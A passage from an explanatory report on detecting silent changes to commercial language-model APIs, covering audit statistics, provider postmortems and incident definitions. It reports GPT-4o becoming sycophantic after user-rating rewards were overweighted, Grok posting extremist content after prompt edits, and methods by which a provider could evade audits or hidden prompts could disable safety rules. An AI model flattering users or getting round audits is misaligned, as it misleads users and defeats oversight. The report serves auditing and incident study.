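The choice of numbers probably explains why the March version scored 70% on Chen and colleagues' composites but nearly always guessed "prime" in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. A model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would produce both results. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's worked answers and found the logic mostly sound.

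The results on happy numbers are better evidence that a habit had changed. The June version did slightly better than the March version when asked only for the answer. It did much worse when asked to work step by step, because it ignored the instruction, and its average reply shrank from 2,163 characters to 10. The results on writing programs fit the same explanation, though with only 50 problems the rise from 52% to 70% could be partly chance. The distinction may matter little to customers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, a change in habits can break software built on a model just as a loss of ability can.

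Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model has not changed. They put about 1,500 opinion questions to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Any test for a changed model has to find a difference larger than this background variation.

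### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random. T is the temperature, which many providers let customers set. Lowering it gives more probability to the token with the highest score. At zero, the software always picks that token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't.

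In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to rounding and server load. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 4s together first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

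The variation arises because a server handles several customers' requests together as a batch, and its routines split long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. When the server is busy, it may add up the numbers for the same request in a different order. This usually changes the result only slightly, but it can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores, and every later token depends on that choice. Many engineers had blamed the processor's parallel cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this does not explain the variation, because a graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

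The lab demonstrated this with Qwen3-235B, whose weights anyone can download. It requested 1,000 answers to one prompt at a temperature of zero and received 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, an article on the experiment. It then replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment shows that answers can differ even when the weights haven't changed, but one prompt on one model can't establish a typical rate of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The fixed order can slow a server down, so customers can't assume that their provider uses it.

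A customer can't detect a changed model by looking for one answer that differs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several API services at temperature zero and ran the same models on their own machines, and the outputs never matched exactly.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. It focuses mainly on providers that serve open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. These providers can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. The test has four steps.

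1. Send the API a set of prompts several times each. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt.
2. Collect the same number of answers from a reference. This can be the published weights on a trusted machine, or the same API at an earlier date.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, described earlier, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Similarity here comes from a string kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" match at four of five positions.
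4. Shuffle the answers between the two samples, as in any MMD test, to check whether the value is significant at the 5% level.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a real change about three times in four. The changes included quantising the model and watermarking its output, which hides a statistical pattern in the word choices. The test could also detect a small amount of extra training on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

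Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one Llama model served by one provider. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They flagged 11 of the 31, whereas a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce fewer than one by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

It is hard to tell from a failed test what caused the difference or how much harm it does. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of the smallest Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did. Perplexity's answers appeared less varied in the samples, which a different sampling setting might explain just as well as a different model. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints' accuracy differed.

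Passing the test also doesn't prove that a provider left the model unchanged. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could alter the answers. One of them, Together AI, said that it quantised models, yet all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

### When the provider hides the change

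Cai and colleagues asked what happens if a dishonest provider tries to avoid detection. One simple method is to send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, the gap between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to q. MMD² depends on the square of that gap:

MMD²(mixture, original) = q² · MMD²(substitute, original)

When q is 20%, only 4% of the original signal remains, and an auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect it. When Cai and colleagues mixed in 20% of answers from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the string test did no better than chance. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. However, Gao and colleagues had found 8-bit versions easier to detect.

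Other methods that use only text did no better. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when telling a model from its quantised version. Standard tests hardly separated the versions either. On a widely used multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model.

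*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder to spot because it sends each prompt to the API only once and uses ordinary questions from real users. The auditor generates 100 answers to every prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then scores these and the API's answer by how probable their tokens are under that copy. Suppose 62 of the 100 reference answers score below the API's answer and four tie with it. The API's answer then gets a random rank between 0.62 and 0.66. A standard statistical test checks whether the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly between zero and one, as they should be if the API serves the same model.

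Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced from none to all of the answers, and scored each test by its average detection rate over that range. Both tests used 100 API calls. False alarms alone would produce a score of 0.05.

| Hidden change | Rank test | String test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit Llama | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 8-bit versions of the three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
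| Hidden prompts that disable safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation, but both usually caught a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, which an intruder might add. The rank test was less sensitive to formatting than the string test. On one commercial service, the string test reported a difference in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so even identical sentences no longer lined up. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

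The rank test works only for models whose weights the auditor can run, which rules out most of the leading commercial models. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider that knows the method and answers suspicious prompts with the genuine model.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, give an auditor more information than text does. Even small changes in the weights affect them. Cai and colleagues considered them the strongest evidence available from software alone, but found that they also vary somewhat with the hardware and the serving program. Providers can also withhold them. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic and Amazon, offered none.

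### Prompts on the border

Most of these tests cost too much to run every hour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal in prompts for which two tokens tie for the highest score. They call these border inputs. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by d, the probability of the leading token is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

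When two tokens are exactly tied, the difference d between their logits is zero and each comes up half the time. Suppose a change to the model moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to get two different answers now almost always gets the same one. A prompt with one clearly leading token would give the same answer before and after.

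Exact ties should almost never happen, but Chauvin and colleagues found many. They attribute these to rounding and to the variation between runs, so the noise that prevents exact matching helps this test. The procedure is short:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the API three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Choose five of them and record 50 answers to each as the reference.
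3. For every later check, request three answers to each prompt and compare them with the reference.

A single prompt would cause too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers in a row will be the same a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

Chauvin and colleagues made small alterations to nine open-weight models and scored each test by the probability that it would rate an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Border inputs scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs scored 0.87 even for a model given a single step of extra training.

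The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on 29 January 2026. Two others, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had also replaced that month, so those providers may have made a similar swap. The remaining five had no such match.

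The method needs border inputs, and Chauvin and colleagues found them for at most 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Some services hide the first tokens that a model produces while reasoning, and others seem to treat a temperature of zero as a special case. The method's sensitivity is also a drawback, because a new graphics processor or compiler can change the output for a border input as easily as new weights can. The method compares the API with its own past behaviour, so it can't detect a substitution that began before monitoring did.

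| Test | What the customer needs | Calls per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| String test (Gao and colleagues) | Text, plus samples from reference weights or an earlier date | About 250 | Mixed answers and formatting differences |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, plus a trusted copy of the model to run | 100 | Closed models and 8-bit quantisation |
| Log-probability comparison | Log-probabilities, plus a trusted copy of the model | Varies | Providers can withhold them |
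| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | Text, a temperature near zero and earlier samples | 15 | Reacts to harmless changes in hardware or software |

### What the provider would have to disclose

All these tests compare outputs with a reference, so a positive result shows only that the outputs differ from it. The cause could be a quantised model, an announced update, a covert substitution or an intruder's hidden instruction. The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause, since a careful attacker may change very little and a legitimate upgrade may change almost everything. Even a known type of change can have different causes. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt, and they attribute these to rogue employees or bad updates.

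During the dispute over GPT-4, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. Cai and colleagues ask providers to publish exact model versions, including any quantisation, and to offer log-probabilities. Investigators would need several kinds of record to tell apart the main explanations for a change in behaviour.

| Possible explanation | Record that would help to confirm it |
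|---|---|
| Announced update | A dated changelog, with a version number attached to every answer |
| Quantisation | The numerical precision of the weights that produced the answer |
| Covert substitution | Independent proof of which weights were running |
| Changed harness | The history of system prompts and default settings |
| Serving fault | Software versions, hardware, and the server that handled each request |
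| Compromise | Logs of who changed what, and with whose approval |

A customer has to trust the provider for most of these records, but hardware can supply some independent proof. Recent processors can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which code and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor and found that the sealed area reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time. The customer must then trust the hardware maker, and the provider must agree to offer the service.

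Such a statement identifies the weights by a hash, a short code computed from the file. Customers of an open-weight model can compute the same hash from the published file. Customers of a closed model can only check whether the hash has changed since last time. If the answers have changed but the hash hasn't, the cause lies in the harness or the servers. If the hash has changed without any announcement, someone replaced the weights, but customers can't tell from the hash whether it was an engineer following instructions or an intruder.

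## What providers' investigations found, 2025 and 2026

A provider can see which server answered a request, which settings were in force and who changed them, but its customers can't. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each investigated complaints that their models had changed, and published the results. They mostly found faults and regressions they had caused themselves, but xAI blamed one episode on an unauthorised change. Outsiders could check few of these findings, because most of the evidence is in the companies' own logs.

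### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that serve the models.

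The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Most users noticed nothing, but a few had a run of bad answers because follow-up messages usually went back to the same server.

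The next bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic identified the misconfiguration and reversed it on 2 September.

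The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable next token sometimes dropped out of the candidates when the temperature was zero. They added the workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time, so two steps could rank different tokens highest.

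On 26 August 2025 the engineers deployed new code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. This routine returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were switched on.

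Anthropic's engineers isolated the bug by reducing it to a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Because both ran the same code, the difference had to come from the chip or its compiler. Anthropic observed the bug directly only in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

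Yet Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models on 9 September without any such reservation. It also described only two bugs and listed both as resolved. The full report, published eight days later, described three bugs and dated the complete rollout of the routing fix on Anthropic's own platform to 16 September.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

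Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming assistant may make a syntax error and then correct it after receiving the error message, so the final result still passes the test. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't see many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

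The symptoms also differed between platforms. Customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon never had more than 0.18% of their requests misrouted, and the corrupted output appeared only on Anthropic's own service. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers could therefore give conflicting reports that were all accurate. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked like ordinary maintenance.

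### How averaging hides a small fault

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose 5% of requests normally fail, and a fault doubles this to 10% for the 0.8% of requests that reach certain servers. The failure rate for all traffic rises to

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 10% = 5.04%

To compare two failure rates p₁ and p₂, an operator needs roughly this many requests in each group:

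n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and during the fault, 0.8% of it affected | 5% and 5.04% | About 4.7 million |
| The same, with 16% affected | 5% and 5.8% | About 12,500 |
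| Affected servers and the rest | 5% and 10% | About 430 |

Averaging over all traffic makes the difference 125 times smaller, and the number of requests needed to detect it grows with the square of that factor. A benchmark is unlikely to reveal the fault, because if someone sent 500 test questions through the normal routing, about four would reach the faulty servers, and the fault would add 0.2 failures on average. For the same reason, it is harder to catch a dishonest provider that swaps in a cheaper model for only some requests.

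Operators don't know beforehand which servers to compare with the rest, but searching for them doesn't take much traffic. If an operator splits the traffic in 100 different ways, such as by chip, region or software version, and applies the Bonferroni correction, each comparison needs about 1,030 requests per group. The affected servers handle 0.8% of traffic, so they receive that many out of every 130,000 or so requests. Recording whether each answer failed is harder. Servers log timeouts automatically, but somebody has to read an answer to see that it is subtly wrong, and the privacy limits apply to that reading.

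Anthropic promised similar remedies: evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, continuous evaluations on the live servers, and better tools for investigating user feedback without compromising privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

From early March 2026, Anthropic received complaints about Claude Code, in which a Claude model reads, edits and tests a programmer's files. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the harness, and says the company could immediately confirm that the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. This pointed to Claude Code's own software, although Anthropic doesn't describe how it checked the API and those systems.

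| Change | In force | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. At the high setting, it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests found the medium setting slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so it made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Users could test whether this was the cause by changing one setting. One wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had lost about a day's work before noticing the new default, and that he had not had a terrible session since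 switching to the maximum. After such feedback, Anthropic restored the old default and called the change the wrong trade-off.

The reasoning bug came from a change meant to reduce processing. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can use it. The servers also keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, but delete it after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Anthropic wanted to drop the old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the program dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session. Each deletion also made the cache unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

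Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the servers queued messages, but only for Anthropic's staff, so their sessions differed from customers' sessions. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. An engineer who compared the staff and public versions would have found no difference and might have ruled out the real cause. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a quick test would miss it. It had already passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm it.

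Anthropic later ran the faulty code through its automated reviewer. Given all the relevant code, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The prompt line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, after several weeks of tests found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a wider range of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

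That is modest evidence. Anthropic doesn't state how many tasks the evaluation contained. If it had 500 and the model normally solved 70% of them, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations also makes a chance drop more likely, though chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears with two models. Removing one line had almost no downside, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain. Anthropic says the line was harmful when combined with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have missed the effect.

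Only the lower effort was active from 4 to 26 March, only the reasoning bug from 7 to 10 April, and none of the three between 10 and 16 April. An operator with dated quality measurements could therefore also look for a separate decline in each of the first two periods and a recovery in the third. Anthropic published no such measurements.

### What users measured for themselves

The most detailed outside evidence came from the logs of one group of programmers. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The analysis suggested that Anthropic was rationing the model's reasoning when its servers were busy, and said that users could no longer see the decline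 once the program stopped showing the reasoning text.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed that explanation. He said that the program had stopped displaying the reasoning, but that this had not changed the amount of reasoning. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a mode, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, that varies the amount of reasoning with the task. The audit's author replied that reasoning had stayed shallow even with effort at its maximum and that mode switched off. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because the logs no longer contained the reasoning.

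InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms in the audit closely match Anthropic's three causes. The timing fits less well, because Claude was already down to 2.8 file reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of the three changes. The new model and its reasoning mode are possible causes, but Anthropic's report doesn't discuss them as such.

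The audit covers only one set of projects, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. In early March the user also went from at most three simultaneous sessions to ten or more, which could also have changed how Claude worked. The hourly figures do not clearly support the theory about busy servers. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was 18% lower outside working hours than during them, although the audit cites early-evening lows as a sign of heavy load.

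Benchmark scores were not decisive either. Some users cited a drop in Claude's results, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two scores came from different sets of tests and that results on the tests they shared differed little, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

Many users also doubted Anthropic's motives. InfoQ quotes one who suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning to save money and used speed as an excuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights, even though the company knowingly accepted slightly lower performance when it changed the default effort. Its internal records could show how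 much cost mattered, but either motive would have had the same effect on users.

Another user claimed that the system prompt still contained the instruction to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed it. The phrases InfoQ quotes from this user, such as "short and concise", differ from the line with the word limits, so both accounts may be right. Anthropic may have removed that line but left other instructions that encouraged brevity.

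### OpenAI's flattering update and an unfinished search

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how a regression can improve the metrics a company watches. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this happened.

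In the final stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers with high scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour flattery over honesty if it has too much weight. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.69. If each signal has half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

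OpenAI's pre-release evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a system to different groups of users, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Because flattery tends to please people, their approval could not reveal the problem. The false "not spam" reports in the mass-mailing example have a similar effect. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

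By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day. The rollback removed the whole update at once, so it couldn't show which part had caused the behaviour. On 29 April, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces. Three days later, OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial but together might have weakened the main reward signal. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes' effects.

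In October 2025, OpenAI also investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool. The Codex team found a combination of gradual changes in behaviour and smaller faults, but no conclusive large issue (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

At least one fault remained. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026), a security measure introduced on 1 October 2025 altered the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started. For some users, these programs then switched to fallback behaviour without warning, which could make Codex feel slow. The fault occurred only on certain set-ups and only in the released version, so testing a development version would not have revealed it. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause and a way to reproduce the fault on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release.

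Fitch could find this fault because the code of Codex's command-line program is public. Other people can inspect the links to the change, the report and the fix. His account doesn't establish how many of the earlier complaints the fault explained.

### Two explanations for Grok's behaviour

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, twice produced extreme political content in 2025. On 14 May it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. On 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. In both cases xAI blamed the instructions given to the model, but its two explanations differ on whether anyone had permission to change them.

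In May 2025, xAI said that someone had modified Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, Gizmodo reported. The change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI also said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks on employees' access, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

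xAI blamed the July incident on its own software update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement that a change to an "upstream code path" on the evening of 7 July had brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers used ablations to find the lines responsible, which included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of a post and to keep the reply engaging. When a thread contained hateful posts, Grok followed their tone.

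| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A line in the system prompt | Code that added outdated instructions |
| Authorisation, by xAI's account | None, and the change bypassed review | xAI does not call the update unauthorised |
| Evidence that could confirm it | Access logs and review records | Code history and the ablation results |
| Preventive measure | Tighter control over who can edit prompts | Removal of the old code and a redesign of the system |

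An ablation can show which words changed Grok's answers in either case, but not who added them or whether that person had permission. Only the May change raises the question of whether someone acted "without lawful authority", the phrase on which the definition of a security incident depends.

Both accounts rest on records that xAI did not publish. Blaming an unauthorised act also suited the company, because the alternative was that it had approved the instruction. xAI had already given the same kind of explanation in February 2025 for another change to Grok's prompt (The Decoder, 2025). That history is consistent with weak access controls, but readers could not verify the explanation either time.

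xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May episode, which gives outsiders some evidence about July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated the public prompt over the holiday weekend of 4 July, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This change and the 7 July code update both came before the offensive posts, and either one, or the two together, could have caused them. Testing Grok with each change separately would show how much each contributed, but xAI published only the lines it blamed, not the measurements. Outsiders also can't see from a published prompt what instructions other code adds before the text reaches the model.

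### How often ordinary faults are to blame

Reviews of many outages give a rough idea of how often each kind of cause occurs, which three companies' best-known mistakes can't show. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had no particular connection with machine learning. Slides by McGlohon (2021) give the review's figure for outages "inherent to ML" as 30%, so about 70% could have happened in software without a learned model. The review also classed 40% of the outages as inherent to distributed systems, in which many computers work together. It classified each outage by both criteria, so the two groups may overlap.

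Chen, Yan and colleagues studied severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services up to February 2024 and assigned each to one main cause (*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, 2025).

| Main cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty processors or networks | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
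| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Mistakes in operation, such as expired credentials | 12.7% |

Configuration, code and operating mistakes together account for 58.7%. The table has no separate category for attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are, although in one case a malicious user got around a limit on how much work a single request could demand. Most of the incidents were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services. Only 10.7% involved poor-quality answers, the symptom in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, and the causes of poor-quality answers may be distributed differently.

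A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), analysed 156 severe incidents and found that about 60% were failures of the software that runs the models. Around 40% of those failures were timeouts, which a monitor can easily detect.

*Ekka* (2026) classifies errors that make answers worse while leaving the service running, in two open-source programs for serving language models. General program logic accounted for 30.6% of the errors, the programs' implementation or configuration of a model for 25.5%, and low-level calculation routines for 24.5%. The rest involved numerical precision. Anthropic's compiler bug belongs to this family. The study collected reports of software bugs, so it shows which kinds of bug are common but not how often quality declines for other reasons.

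All these figures also depend on which incidents were detected. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Underwood (2021), at Google, warned that the public is often first to notice machine-learning incidents because model quality is hard to monitor. *FailureAtlas* (2026) argues that silent failures, which pass every standard health check, are under-represented in bug reports and postmortems because most operators have no way to notice them. Those operators would also miss an attack that changed a model's answers slightly and left the service running normally.

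## Security incident or malfunction: the official definitions

When a change in behaviour has done damage, the operator has to decide who should deal with it. Security staff look for an intruder and preserve evidence, while engineers usually want to repair and restart the system. Official definitions of a security incident help the operator decide which to do first. In the United States, much of the guidance on applying them comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards.

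### From event to declared incident

NIST (2025) finalised the current edition of its incident-response guide, SP 800-61r3, in April 2025. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, to give the guide its full title, separate three things:

- An event is anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update.
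- An adverse event is an event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A power failure counts, and so does an attack.
- A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that meets a definition in federal law.

An organisation declares an incident when an adverse event meets criteria that the organisation has set. Suppose a spam filter's accuracy falls by 10 points overnight for no known reason. One mail provider might declare an incident straight away while another waits for a sign of intrusion, such as a login from an unfamiliar address, and both would be following the guide. A declaration is therefore a decision about how to respond, and it doesn't prove that anyone attacked the system. Comparing two companies' incident counts also requires knowing the criteria each company uses.

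*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives the legal definition of an incident. An occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority, it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it breaks, or is about to break, the law or an organisation's security or acceptable-use rules.

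### What "without lawful authority" decides

CISA works with companies and other agencies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). The group's playbook for AI incidents adapts the legal definition, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the adapted version. This version covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them. As in the law, the danger must be to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

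Under this wording, identical changes can be classified differently. Suppose somebody raises the score above which a spam filter sends a message to the junk folder, and the filter then misses twice as much spam. This is a regression if an engineer did it with approval, but a security incident if an intruder did it with a stolen password. The filter's outputs and the entry in the configuration history are the same in both cases, and the entry may name only the engineer's account. To tell the cases apart, the operator needs to know who was using the account and whether anyone had approved the change. The classification of the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt therefore depended heavily on xAI's claim that nobody had authorised it.

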